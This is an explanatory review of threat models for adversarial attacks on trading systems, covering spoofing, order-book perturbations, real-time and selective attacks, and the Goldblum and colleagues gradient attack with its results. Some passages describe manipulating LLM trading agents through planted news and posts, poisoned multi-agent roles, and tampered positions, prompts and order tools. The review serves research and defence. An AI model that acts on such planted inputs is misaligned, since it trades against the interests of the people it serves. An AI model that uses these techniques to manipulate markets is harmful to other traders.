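# Realistic threat models for adversarial attacks on deep learning trading systems

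## How a learned trading system works and what it means to attack one

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide when to buy and sell financial assets and to send the orders. High-frequency trading is its fastest branch, in which programs place large numbers of orders too quickly for a person to check. These programs used to run on hand-written rules or simple statistical models. Many now contain a neural network, a model whose numerical parameters come from training on past data. A well-known weakness of neural networks is that a small, carefully chosen change to an input can make the output badly wrong. Most research on this weakness concerns images, but trading programs take their inputs from a public market, where anyone with a brokerage account can change them slightly. The danger depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change, wants and can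 afford. For example, a threat model for trading might describe a rival trader with $100,000 and no inside knowledge who wants other people's programs to buy.

### From market data to an order

Most automated trading systems work in three steps. The system prepares incoming market data, a model forecasts the price, and a set of rules turns the forecast into a trade. The learned forecasting model is the *price predictor*, which some papers call an "alpha model" or "valuation model".

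*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) describes a small trading system built as a target for the paper's own attacks. A broker sends the system one record a minute for a given stock, containing the opening, highest, lowest and closing price and the number of shares traded. The system divides the last 25 records into five blocks of five minutes. For each block it computes the average price, the standard deviation (how much the price varied) and the slope of a line through the closing prices. It then replaces the averages with log returns, which are the logarithm of one block's average divided by the previous block's average. Together with one entry each for the last minute and the last hour, this gives 17 numbers. A neural network uses them to forecast whether the price will increase or decrease by the end of the next five minutes.

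Execution rules turn the network's forecast into trades. A simple rule might be to buy 200 shares whenever the forecast chance of a price increase exceeds 55 per cent and the firm holds fewer than 1,000 shares. Firms keep their real rules secret, and those rules also have to allow for fees, delays, regulation and an order's place in the queue, according to Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*. But the rules are mostly fixed, so anyone who controls the forecast controls much of the trading, within any position limits the rules set.

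The predictors that Goldblum and colleagues attacked are faster. Each takes in one minute of data at a hundred snapshots a second and forecasts whether the price will be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later. The snapshots come from the order book, so outsiders can try to manipulate the forecast by placing orders.

### The order book

An *order book* is an exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, by price and size. More than half of the world's financial markets use one (Gould, Porter and colleagues, *Limit Order Books*, 2010). A trader who sends a limit order sets a price, and the order waits in the book until somebody accepts that price. A market order trades immediately against the best waiting orders. Under the most common rule, the order with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the oldest order trades first. A trader can cancel a waiting order at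 any time before it trades.

Here is an invented order book for a stock trading at about $9, before and after a trader adds one limit order to buy 600 shares at $8.98.

| Side | Price | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $9.03 | 500 | 500 |
| Sell | $9.02 | 400 | 400 |
| Sell | $9.01 | 300 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.00 | 300 | 300 |
| Buy | $8.99 | 400 | 400 |
| Buy | $8.98 | 500 | 1,100 |

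The best buy price (the bid) is $9.00, the best sell price (the ask) is $9.01, and the mid-price halfway between them is $9.005. The new order changes none of these prices and no shares trade, but it does change the data everyone receives. Nasdaq's TotalView-ITCH feed, for example, carries a message for each order added, cancelled or executed, with timestamps in nanoseconds. Within moments, every subscriber's copy of the book shows 1,100 shares at $8.98, and buy orders make up 60 per cent of the displayed shares, up from 50.

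The predictors of Goldblum and colleagues take in a single number per snapshot, the size-weighted average. With price $p_i$ and size $s_i$ at each level on both sides of the book, it is

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

In the example, the average falls from 21,612/2,400 = $9.005 to 27,000/3,000 = $9.000. The extra buy orders pull it down because they add weight at a low price, even though most traders would take them as a sign of extra demand and a hint of higher prices. An attacker who guesses wrongly which features the victim computes could therefore push the forecast the wrong way.

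If the trader had instead bought 300 shares with a market order, the order would have consumed the whole queue at $9.01, raising the ask to $9.02 and the mid-price to $9.010. The trader would also have paid $2,703 and would own 300 shares.

Traders could protect themselves by ignoring the displayed sizes, but they would lose useful information. Gould and colleagues cite several studies in which the quantities waiting at the bid and the ask help to predict price changes. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) uses the difference between those two queues as its predictor.

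### Adversarial perturbations and spoofing

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to a model's input chosen to make its output wrong. The 600 shares above would be one if the trader had picked that size and price because they change the output of somebody's predictor from "about the same" to "down".

*Spoofing*, which is much older than neural networks, means placing orders one intends to cancel, to fake supply or demand. A trader who wants to sell at a good price might post buy orders for several thousand shares just below the bid, wait for others to raise their own bids, sell to them, and cancel the buy orders. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress outlawed spoofing on futures and swaps venues registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Spoofing in shares falls under more general law against manipulation. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* section,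 the provision at issue in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...".

Intent matters a great deal here because many algorithms routinely submit orders and withdraw them at once, often to search for hidden orders. In 2013 guidance, the CFTC therefore read the statute as requiring more than recklessness, and it exempted cancellations made as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. A partly filled order can still be a spoof, and a single instance is enough to violate the statute. The guidance's examples of spoofing include orders that create a false appearance of market depth.

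Goldblum and colleagues regard spoof orders as crude, hand-made adversarial perturbations, which is fair when the victim is a model. But some adversarial perturbations are not spoofing. An attacker who falsifies a price feed perturbs the model's input without placing any order. A trader who places orders to sway a predictor also perturbs its input, but does not meet the statutory definition of spoofing if the trader is willing to have those orders filled.

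### How trading differs from image recognition

An order reaches the victim's data exactly as the attacker entered it, whereas someone attacking a camera-based system has to alter an object, such as a stop sign, and hope that the alteration survives the camera. Placing an order is also lawful in itself, so any trader may legally change part of the input. A trader can add orders but can remove other people's only by trading with them. Every order must be for whole shares and at a permitted price step, and new orders cannot change the data from minutes that have already passed.

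Time is a bigger obstacle. The usual attack methods start from a complete input and improve a perturbation over many rounds of computation. *ROOM* (2022) objects that these methods assume an unlimited time budget. One widely used method needs about an hour to prepare a single speech recording, and market prices will have moved long before then. If an attacker works through the order book, the book may also look quite different by the time the orders arrive.

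An attacker who flips a price forecast may be correcting it, because nobody knows at 10:25 whether a price will be higher at 10:30. In image classification, by contrast, anyone can look at a photograph of a cat and know the right label. Nehemya and colleagues point out that if the attacker wants "increase" and the model would have answered "increase" anyway, an ill-fitting perturbation can change the answer to "decrease". Predictors are also often wrong with no attacker present. Profitable ones typically beat a simple baseline by only a few percentage points, so when three outcomes are equally common, they are wrong more than half the time.

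Finally, unlike changing a pixel, placing an order requires capital and can lose money. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the *capital required*, which is the total value of all the orders the attacker places, from the *cost*, which is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares by the end of the attack. The 600-share order requires $5,388 of capital. If the trader cancels it in time, its cost is zero apart from fees. If the price drops to $8.98 first, the trader may end up owning 600 shares of a falling stock. An order at the best price has more effect on a predictor that relies on the front queues, but it is also the most likely to trade.

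### Terms for what an attacker knows, sees and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, like an employee who has copied a trading firm's network and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows none of the internals, like an outsider who only suspects that some firms run neural networks on Ford shares. In a *gray-box* attack, the attacker has partial information, like a rival who has watched a program's past trades or knows which features it computes. NIST's black-box category also includes some attackers who can submit inputs to a model and read its answers. That access is common with online services, but a trading firm does not sell forecasts to its competitors, so an outsider has to infer them from unlabeled trades.

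A perturbation is *causal* if each change depends only on data already seen. A causal attacker choosing an order at 10:00:30 can use the order book only up to that moment. A *non-causal* perturbation also uses later data, as when a researcher with a recording of the whole minute places an order at second 5 because of what happens at second 50. In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) name trading as a case where only causal attacks are possible and express the restriction as a formula, though their own test was on voice commands. They also explain that as the attacker observes more of the data, less of it remains to be influenced.

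A *targeted* attack forces one chosen output. For example, an attacker with shares to sell might force "increase". An *untargeted* attack forces any wrong output. It might change a correct "increase" to either "decrease" or "about the same", so the attacker could hardly plan a trade around it.

An attacker who is short of time can use a *universal perturbation*, a single fixed change that is computed in advance and meant to work on most inputs. In a market, it could be a schedule of orders (for example, a set number of shares two levels below the bid at second 10 and a set number above the ask at second 20) that the attacker replays on any morning. The drawback is that the schedule doesn't adjust to what the market is doing that day.

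Attackers who lack the victim's model can train a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for it, perhaps on the same public Nasdaq data. They build the attack on the surrogate and hope it will *transfer*, meaning that it also works on a model it wasn't built on. For example, a set of orders designed to fool the attacker's small network might also fool a hedge fund's larger one.

A *replay experiment* is a test on recorded market data, in which other traders cannot react to the attacker. If a researcher inserts an order for 600 shares into a recording from 2019, the other recorded orders stay the same, whereas live traders might have cancelled theirs or sold to the attacker. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that change the victim's output. If the inserted orders alter the forecast in 30 recorded minutes out of 100, the rate is 30 per cent. Studies calculate this rate differently.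 Goldblum and colleagues include only inputs that the model had classified correctly and that lay outside the target class. Nehemya and colleagues report the share of all inputs that end up with the target label, including those that already had it. If the target label is "increase" and the predictor gives that answer half the time anyway, an attacker who does nothing scores zero by the first method and 50 per cent by the second.

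### Traders that learn to act, and traders that read

Some systems learn to trade by reinforcement learning and have no separate forecast to attack. The program tries out actions, receives a reward such as profit, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. A typical use is market making, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time to earn the gap between the two prices, at the risk of being left with unwanted stock. In this literature, "adversarial" can also describe a training method. The adversary in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) makes the simulated market difficult so that the market maker learns to cope, and does not represent a person trying to cheat.

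An *LLM trading agent* is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that reads market data and text and issues trading decisions. The agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) receives each trading day's prices, volume and technical indicators, along with news, social media posts and company information. It returns a decision in a fixed format that other software can execute. Larger designs divide the work. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) examines one in which language models fill separate analyst, researcher, trader and risk-manager roles. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), private investors already trade real money with agents they built themselves. Many such agents could decide once a day and hold positions for several days, which would give an attacker hours to prepare, compared with seconds or less for a high-frequency system.

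### Routes in

Anyone with access to a market can place orders, which the exchange passes on to the victim along with everyone else's. An attacker can corrupt a price feed by intercepting the data between broker and trader or by breaking into the broker's systems, and a dishonest broker can corrupt its own feed. Anyone can publish text, such as a false news story or a batch of posts, where a program will collect it. An intruder or a disloyal employee can use the firm's systems to alter the model, its training data or its instructions.

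Results for one attack route seldom apply unchanged to another. Nehemya and colleagues assume an attacker who rewrites the victim's price records directly, buys nothing, and takes no market risk. A trader who can only place orders would have to move the actual price to produce the same records, and would bear the cost of those trades.

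## What an attacker can see, change and aim for: the formal definitions

"Black-box" and "white-box" describe only what an attacker knows. Someone who posts false rumours and a broker who falsifies prices are both black-box attackers if neither has seen the victim's network, but only the broker can rewrite the victim's inputs. The labels are also used inconsistently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that earlier papers used "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different assumptions, often with several meanings for the same word. A threat model is clearer if it states each of the attacker's advantages separately.

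### A threat model as a list of choices

Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, describe an attacker by knowledge, goal and action. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, likewise separates knowledge, constraints and objectives. The table below divides these categories further for trading systems, since an attacker can be strong in one row and weak in another.

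| Choice | One end of the range | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of weights and architecture | None; trains a surrogate | Has a copy of the network |
| Knowledge of features | Guesses from common practice | Knows every number the system computes |
| Knowledge of training data | Buys similar market data | Has the firm's own data |
| Knowledge of current position | Guesses from visible trades | Reads the firm's account |
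| Access | Places orders or publishes text | Rewrites the price feed, stored records or model |
| Timing | Fixes all changes in advance | Sees a complete input before changing it |
| Goal | Any wrong forecast | One chosen forecast, trade or loss |
| Budget | A few orders, posts or altered records | No practical limit |
| Risk of detection | Must go unnoticed for months | Needs to succeed only once |

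The current position is in the table because the same forecast can lead to different trades. Under the simple buying rule described earlier, a system that already holds 1,000 shares buys nothing, however high its forecast. An attacker who could see the firm's holdings would therefore know when an attack was pointless. An attacker with more access could change the system's record of those holdings. *TradeTrap* (2025), a test suite for LLM trading agents, lists the agent's stored positions and order history as one of four places to interfere, along with its incoming news and data, its planning prompts and the tools that place its orders.

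An attacker's knowledge and access vary independently. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the attacker knows nothing about the agent's model or prompt, has no capital and cannot take over a major news agency. The attacker can only post text where the agent will collect it. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examines agents that trade options, and its attacker also writes text and numbers into sources the agent reads. But this attacker knows the design of the agent's prompts and tools and every documented safeguard, since these are public for most of the systems in the study. The paper invokes Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

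NIST groups attackers' goals by whether they target integrity, availability or privacy. For a trading system, an attack on integrity produces a wrong forecast, an attack on availability stops the system from trading in time, and an attack on privacy copies the model or its training data. A wrong forecast is rarely the attacker's final goal, so some studies define success by a later effect. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, the attacker succeeds if the agent sends an order with a different risk from the one it would have sent if its inputs had not been manipulated.

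Papers define the attacker's budget in units that are hard to compare. Goldblum and colleagues cap the dollar value of the attacker's orders. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating LLM agents, allows the attacker a fixed number of posts a day. Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026), in *SAMLAF*, describe an attacker who tampers with a price feed but may alter only one time unit, such as one day's price for one stock. The attack is limited in this way because a small one-off error looks like a communication fault, whereas obvious tampering could prompt the system's owners to change broker, which would end the attack. This attacker also cannot see inside the system, so they cannot tell which day to choose or how large to make the change.

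How much knowledge and access to grant the attacker depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a test of a defence should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. That makes sense for a defence that must work even if such details leak, but it grants too much for estimating whether a stranger could fool a hedge fund. The same paper holds that lengthening the attacker's computation from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust, but in trading it may well do so. Goldblum and colleagues' predictors forecast only ten seconds ahead, so an attacker who had to compute afresh for each input would be too late. The delay would not stop an attacker who had prepared the whole perturbation in advance.

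### A predictor small enough to check by hand

Suppose a predictor takes in four successive price changes, in cents, and computes

$$\text{score} = 0.1x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.3x_3 + 0.4x_4.$$

The model outputs "up" if the score is positive and "down" otherwise. For the inputs −3, −1, 2 and −4, the score is −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.5, so the output is "down".

An attacker who wants "up" and can change all four inputs equally has to add more than 1.5 cents to each, because the weights add up to 1. If the attacker can still change only the last two inputs, whose combined weight is 0.7, they have to add more than 1.5/0.7 ≈ 2.14 cents to each.

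The attacker can choose the direction without seeing any of the inputs, because all four weights are positive and raising any input raises the score. The size of the change needed does depend on the inputs, but the attacker can fix it in advance at 1.5 cents, add that every time and accept some failures. Suppose the untouched scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The attack raises every score by 1.5, so the output is "up" whenever the original score was above −1.5, which happens 84 per cent of the time. This is a universal targeted attack, and it needs no forecast of the market. The simplest attacker in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* does much the same with text, spending each day's allowance of posts on bad news about one stock regardless of events.

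An untargeted attacker needs to know the current output first, because it has to push up to change a "down" and down to change an "up". In the next table, one attacker does nothing and the others all change every input by 1.5 cents.

| Attacker | Share of "up" forecasts | Share of forecasts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Always adds 1.5 | 84% | 34% |
| Tosses a coin to add or subtract 1.5 | 50% | 34% |
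| Knows the output and pushes against it | 50% | 68% |

An attacker who picks a direction by coin toss changes as many forecasts as one who always pushes up, so the share of changed forecasts does not show whether the attacker controls the result. An attacker who knows the current output can change twice as many, but a changed forecast may still turn out to be right. Goldblum and colleagues list three unrealistic assumptions in their own first set of attacks: that the attacker knows the correct answer in advance, the later data, and the victim's model.

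The attacker who always adds 1.5 could truthfully report a success rate of 84 per cent by counting every "up" forecast, 34 per cent by counting only forecasts that changed, or 68 per cent by considering only forecasts that started as "down". The 84 per cent means little unless the reader knows that 50 per cent of forecasts were "up" without an attack. For this reason, Nehemya and colleagues report results for untouched data and for random changes of the same size alongside those for their universal attack.

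In a neural network, unlike in this predictor, raising an input may raise the forecast one minute and lower it the next. An attacker therefore has to test whether a fixed perturbation works on most inputs. An attacker who can watch the data and adapt the perturbation might do better.

### Attacking while the data are still arriving

Gong and colleagues give a formula for such an attacker. An input consists of $n$ points, $x_1$ to $x_n$, which arrive one at a time. The perturbation added at time $t$ is

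$$r_t = \begin{cases} g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1}) & \text{if } d+1 < t \le n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the attacker's program, the perturbation generator, and $d$ is the delay, in time steps, between seeing data and delivering a change. For an attacker who places orders, the delay would include the time to receive the market data, choose an order, send it and wait for it to appear in the feed. The victim decides from all $n$ perturbed points, and the attacker looks for the smallest set of changes that alters the decision.

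In the toy predictor, the delay determines how many inputs the attacker can still change. If $d = 0$, the attacker can change $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, and needs to change each by more than 1.67 cents. If $d = 1$, only $x_3$ and $x_4$ remain, which gives the figure of 2.14 cents. If $d = 2$, only $x_4$ remains, and the attacker needs to change it by more than 3.75 cents. With a longer delay, the attacker cannot change any of the inputs.

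Even these figures assume an attacker with hindsight. With a delay of one step, the attacker must commit to $r_3$ after seeing only $x_1 = -3$, and to $r_4$ after seeing only $x_1$ and $x_2$. The attacker doesn't know about the final −4 at either point, and that value alone contributes −1.6 to the score.

An attacker who waits would see more data but have less left to change. Gong and colleagues handle this trade-off by continually revising an estimate of the best perturbation for the remaining points as the data come in. This works to the extent that early data predict later data. Speech is strongly predictable in this way and price changes much less so, although the quantities waiting in an order book often persist from one snapshot to the next.

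Training the generator by trial and error is slow, because the result of an attack is known only after the last point. Gong and colleagues instead had it imitate a non-causal attacker, the "expert", which was given complete recordings and searched for a good perturbation for each. They then cut every recording into partial ones, matching what a real-time attacker would have heard after one step, two steps and so on, and paired each part with the expert's choice. Finally, they trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one point at a time, to predict that choice from the partial recording. The trained network does not have to search, so each decision takes a short, fixed time.

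They tested the method on one-second recordings of ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and had to decide when to play them. At the loudest setting, the expert changed the recogniser's output for 90.5 per cent of recordings, and the real-time generator did so for 43.5 per cent. The generator did worse partly because it acted early. In one recording, it had already played three of its five bursts by the time its estimates settled, halfway through the speech.

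But the gap between 90.5 and 43.5 per cent reflects the generator's imperfect imitation of the expert as well as its ignorance of the future. In live use, the generator's timing differed from the expert's by 0.1135 seconds on average, and the difference was still 0.1091 seconds when it had the entire recording to work from. Most of the timing error therefore came from imperfect imitation, which better training might reduce.

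A trader would face obstacles that this test leaves out. The expert could query the recogniser without limit and read its confidence scores, whereas a rival trader would have to train against a surrogate. A single waiting order can also alter many later inputs, unlike a burst of noise, which ends at once.

*ROOM* divides the attacker's computing time into an offline budget, before the input arrives, and an online budget, afterwards. A universal perturbation uses only the offline budget, while a conventional attack on a particular input uses only the online one. *ROOM* uses both by computing a general pattern offline and then adjusting it to the particular input. This produced attacks on image classifiers up to 90 times faster than existing methods. However, the adjustment cannot begin until the whole image is available, so the method does not help an attacker who must act before all the data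 has arrived.

### Choosing which inputs to attack

An attacker who wants to avoid detection must also choose which inputs to alter. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who intercepts a stream of $n$ items and may alter at most $k$ of them, and it includes financial markets among its examples. The attacker must decide on each item as it arrives and cannot change that decision later. $k$ is limited because each additional attack raises the risk of detection, particularly by defences that keep a record of earlier inputs.

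This closely resembles the *secretary problem*, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. If there is one post and many candidates, the best rule is to reject roughly the first 37 per cent and then hire the next person who is better than all of them. This finds the best candidate about 37 per cent of the time. In the attack, the inputs are the candidates and the attacker has $k$ posts to fill. An input's value is the victim's loss after the perturbation, which is higher the more wrong the victim's answer is.

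Mladenovic and colleagues propose VIRTUAL+, an algorithm that observes the first part of the stream without attacking and keeps a list of the $k$ highest values. It then attacks any item whose value exceeds the lowest on the list, replaces that lowest value with the new one, and stops after $k$ attacks. They evaluate it by its competitive ratio, which is the expected total value of the items it attacks divided by the total value of the best $k$ items in the whole stream. They prove that, for long streams, this ratio is at least 0.427 when $k = 2$ and 0.477 when $k = 4$.

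An outsider has only a surrogate's estimate of each value. Suppose that an item truly among the best $k$ has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of also ranking among the surrogate's best $k$. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that the competitive ratio is then at least $\gamma$ times the original guarantee. With $k = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, this guarantees the attacker about 21 per cent of the best possible total.

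The experiments with VIRTUAL+ used image classifiers that the attacker could not query. A one-step attack on photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set succeeded 59.2 per cent of the time when 1,000 photographs were picked at random. When VIRTUAL+ picked them, the rate rose to 85.2 per cent, close to the 86.5 per cent achieved by picking with hindsight. VIRTUAL+ helped more when most attacks failed. Against a handwritten-digit model trained to resist attacks, with ten attempts allowed, the success rate was 2.1 per cent with random choice and 68.2 per cent with VIRTUAL+.

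The theory fits markets less well than shuffled photographs. Its guarantee assumes that items arrive in random order, but the first hour of a trading day is the busiest, so an attacker who spent that hour watching would set a standard from unusual data. Calculating the loss also requires the correct answer, which nobody has yet for a price forecast. An attacker with a target prediction, such as "up", could use the surrogate's score for that prediction instead. The theory also assumes that the attacker sees each item in full before altering it, which is possible for someone who intercepts a price feed but not for someone who places orders.

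*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) applies selective attacks to forecasts of household electricity use. Its white-box attacker keeps only recent data and attacks when the forecaster's prediction interval, the range expected to contain the next value, is among the widest tenth of recent intervals. The paper reports that forecast error rose by a factor of up to 2.42, with attacks on fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. It describes these as moments when the model is most confident, but a wide interval normally indicates uncertainty. The error figure covers only the attacked steps, so some of the increase could come from picking moments that are hard to forecast anyway.

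### Attacks that change the market itself

Falsifying a price feed alters the victim's data and leaves the market alone. An order that moves the price also affects what other people pay next, and so changes the later data as well. Chen and Zhu model this second case. In their formulation, the next value of the series depends on its past values and on the sum $w_t + u_t$, where $w_t$ is random noise and $u_t$ is the attacker's push at time $t$. The victim forecasts the series from its recent values. The attacker wants each forecast $y_{t+1|t}$, made at time $t$ about time $t+1$, to match a chosen target $y^{\dagger}_{t+1|t}$, and pays for every push. In the simplest version, the attacker minimises the expected value of

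$$\sum_t \left(y_{t+1|t} - y^{\dagger}_{t+1|t}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_t u_t^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes pushes more expensive.

For example, an attacker might want to raise a forecast by 1 cent with a single push of $u$ cents to the latest value, which the forecaster gives a weight of 0.4. If $\lambda$ sets the penalty for larger pushes, the attacker minimises $(0.4u - 1)^2 + \lambda u^2$ by choosing $u = 0.4/(0.16 + \lambda)$. With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the attacker pushes by 2.5 cents and hits the target exactly. With $\lambda = 0.16$, the best push is 1.25 cents and the forecast rises by only half a cent. An attacker who faces a penalty may therefore rationally stop well short of the target.

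In a longer attack, each push carries over into later values, so the attacker must plan ahead. When the data follow a complicated process, Chen and Zhu's attacker plans several steps, carries out only the first, and plans again from the series' new position. The final push is always zero, because it could affect only forecasts that the attacker does not care about.

Their black-box attacker first records the series and the victim's forecasts for a while, then fits a simple linear model to each and uses those models to attack. A rival trader could record the prices but not the forecasts. The cost term is also a simplification. It depends only on the size of the push, whereas a trader's actual cost depends on what the market does next, and the trader may make a profit. A threat model can capture this only if the attacker buys and sells in the same market as the victim, as in *Gray-box Adversarial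 Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023).

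## Experiments that give the attacker the model and the future

In the first half of their paper, Goldblum and colleagues test how badly a price predictor can fail by giving an attacker knowledge that no outsider would have. Their untargeted attack relies on a copy of the predictor, the whole recorded minute and the correct answer, all of which they call unrealistic advantages.

### The recordings and the predictors

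The recordings cover the Nasdaq order books of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia in September and October 2019. Goldblum and colleagues used one month of data per stock, training on the first sixteen trading days and testing on the last four. They kept only the busy first hour of each day. The data came from LOBSTER, an academic service that rebuilds order books from Nasdaq's feed, according to the University of Vienna's *Lobster* page. Orders waiting on other exchanges therefore do not appear.

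Each snapshot lists the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices, with the number of shares at each. If the book holds $S$ shares with a size-weighted average of $A$, adding $a$ shares at price $p$ shifts the average by

$$\frac{SA + ap}{S + a} - A = \frac{a(p - A)}{S + a}.$$

In the earlier example, the book held 2,400 shares at an average of $9.005, and adding 600 shares at $8.98 lowered the average by $0.005. At $8.99, they would have lowered it by only 600 × 0.015/3,000 = $0.003. Added shares move the average more when their price is further from it, but no number of them can move the average beyond the highest or lowest listed price.

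The predictor's only input is the 6,000 size-weighted average prices from one minute of snapshots. It forecasts how this average will change over the next ten seconds, and "about the same" is the correct answer for a third of the training data.

Goldblum and colleagues trained three models per stock. The linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, like the toy predictor above. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network with four hidden layers of 8,000 units and about 240 million weights. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with three layers of 100 units.

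None of the models forecasts well. Test accuracy ranged from 34.15 to 37.11 per cent, while random guessing would score 33.33. Even that small lead is uncertain. Goldblum and colleagues give a standard error of half a point, which would be right for 10,000 independent test minutes, but four hours of test data contain only 240 separate minutes. If every ten-second forecast window were counted as independent, there would still be only 1,440 of them, and the standard error would be about 1.2 points, close to the linear Ford model's 1.3-point lead over guessing.

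It is also unclear whether anyone could trade on such forecasts. Goldblum and colleagues remark that profitable predictors beat random guessing by only a few percentage points, but the study they cite is less encouraging. Byrd and Balch (2019), in *Intra-day Equity Price Prediction using Deep Learning*, tested a small neural network that bet on each day's closing prices. Before October 2008, its trades were right 57.7 per cent of the time and made money. Afterwards, they were right 51.9 per cent of the time and lost money, even though they were still right more often than random trades, which were right half the time.

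Newer predictors do better. In *Event History Over Scale*, Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026) compared several on recordings from 2021 and 2024, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the three answers equal weight. The best scored about 0.59 on Bank of America shares roughly ten seconds ahead, and 0.40 on Apple shares roughly five seconds ahead. These scores are not comparable with Goldblum and colleagues' accuracies, because the newer study uses smoothed prices. Schaurecker and colleagues also set the threshold for "up" and "down" using the whole test period, so they warn against expecting the same scores in live use. The scores still suggest that the 2019 models are poor stand-ins for a good predictor. Goldblum and colleagues chose those models for simplicity, not to compete with trading firms' own.

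One of the newer networks has only 7,203 parameters and reads the 128 most recent order messages instead of averages. An attacker who sent a burst of 32 small orders would fill a quarter of its input. Schaurecker and colleagues measured its accuracy and speed but not its resistance to attack, so the effect of such a burst is unknown.

### Carrying an order forward through the recording

A waiting order stays in the book, so an attacker's order has to appear in many snapshots. Goldblum and colleagues let the attacker add whole shares at any of the twenty listed prices in any snapshot, but not remove shares or add new prices. A program then carries each added order forward through the minute at its own price. When the recording shows a trade at that price, the program counts all the attacker's shares there as traded and removes them. It adds the attacker's remaining shares to the recorded sizes,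 recalculates the averages and passes them to the predictor.

Here is an invented example with five snapshots, in which the attacker places buy orders at $8.99.

| Snapshot | New attack order | Recorded trade at $8.99? | Attack shares in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | No | 100 |
| 2 | None | No | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | No | 150 |
| 4 | None | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | No | 20 |

The attacker has ordered 170 shares, so the capital required is 170 × $8.99 = $1,528.30. The attacker has bought 150 of them, and if the stock is worth $8.98 at the end, the cost is $1.50. A third measure, *relative size*, is the attacker's waiting shares as a percentage of all the shares in the book over the minute. If the recorded book held 2,400 shares in every snapshot, the relative size would be 370 out of 12,000, or about 3 per cent.

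In a real queue, a trade for 30 shares would leave most of those 150 waiting. The rule probably makes the attack look harder than it is, since it clears the attacker's orders from the book too early. Backtests often simplify in a similar way. MultiCharts' *Limit Order Execution Assumptions* describes a setting that fills a limit order when a trade takes place at its price or better.

A more serious problem is that other traders cannot react, as in any replay experiment. According to the documentation for Hftbacktest, a software library for testing strategies on recorded data, the replayed depth and trades cannot change, even when the tester's own order would have used up some of the shares on offer. In the example, the seller in snapshot 4 sells to both the original buyer and the attacker.

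The average cost of an attack was below $1 for every stock and model. Goldblum and colleagues explain that few of the orders trade within a minute and that prices rise about as often as they fall, so gains and losses roughly cancel out. A single attack could still lose much more. The average also excludes fees, which could easily exceed it, though Byrd and Balch note that exchanges pay rebates on some limit orders that trade. Because the cost was so low, Goldblum and colleagues limited the attacker's capital to $100,000 instead.

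### Searching for the most damaging orders

The attack can add shares at 20 prices in each of 6,000 snapshots. That makes 120,000 places, far too many to try every combination, so the attack uses *gradient ascent*, which improves a set of orders step by step.

The predictor gives each of its three answers a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. If that probability is 40 per cent, the loss is 0.92, and if it drops to 30 per cent, the loss rises to 1.20. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how quickly the loss would rise as shares were added in each of the 120,000 places. This list of slopes is the gradient. The attack then repeats four steps:

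1. Calculate the gradient for the current orders.
2. Change the order sizes in proportion to it, multiplied by a random number between 0 and 40.
3. Round the sizes to whole shares and add up the capital required.
4. Stop if the forecast is now wrong, if the capital exceeds $100,000, or after 200 rounds.

Step 3 rounds any fraction of 0.05 or more up to a whole share, because ordinary rounding would erase most of the small changes.

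For comparison, Goldblum and colleagues also placed orders at random, with a budget of more than $2 million each time. The next table gives accuracy in per cent. "Correct forecasts lost" is the fall in accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on untouched data. The capital figure is an average over successful attacks only.

| Stock and model | Untouched | Random orders | Attack | Correct forecasts lost | Average capital |
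|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.66 | 34.39 | 16.66 | 52% | $26,808 |
| Ford, MLP | 36.56 | 33.12 | 7.22 | 80% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.40 | 37.26 | 21.76 | 40% | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.41 | 35.03 | 19.53 | 46% | $34,513 |
| General Electric, MLP | 36.87 | 33.65 | 9.87 | 73% | $23,853 |
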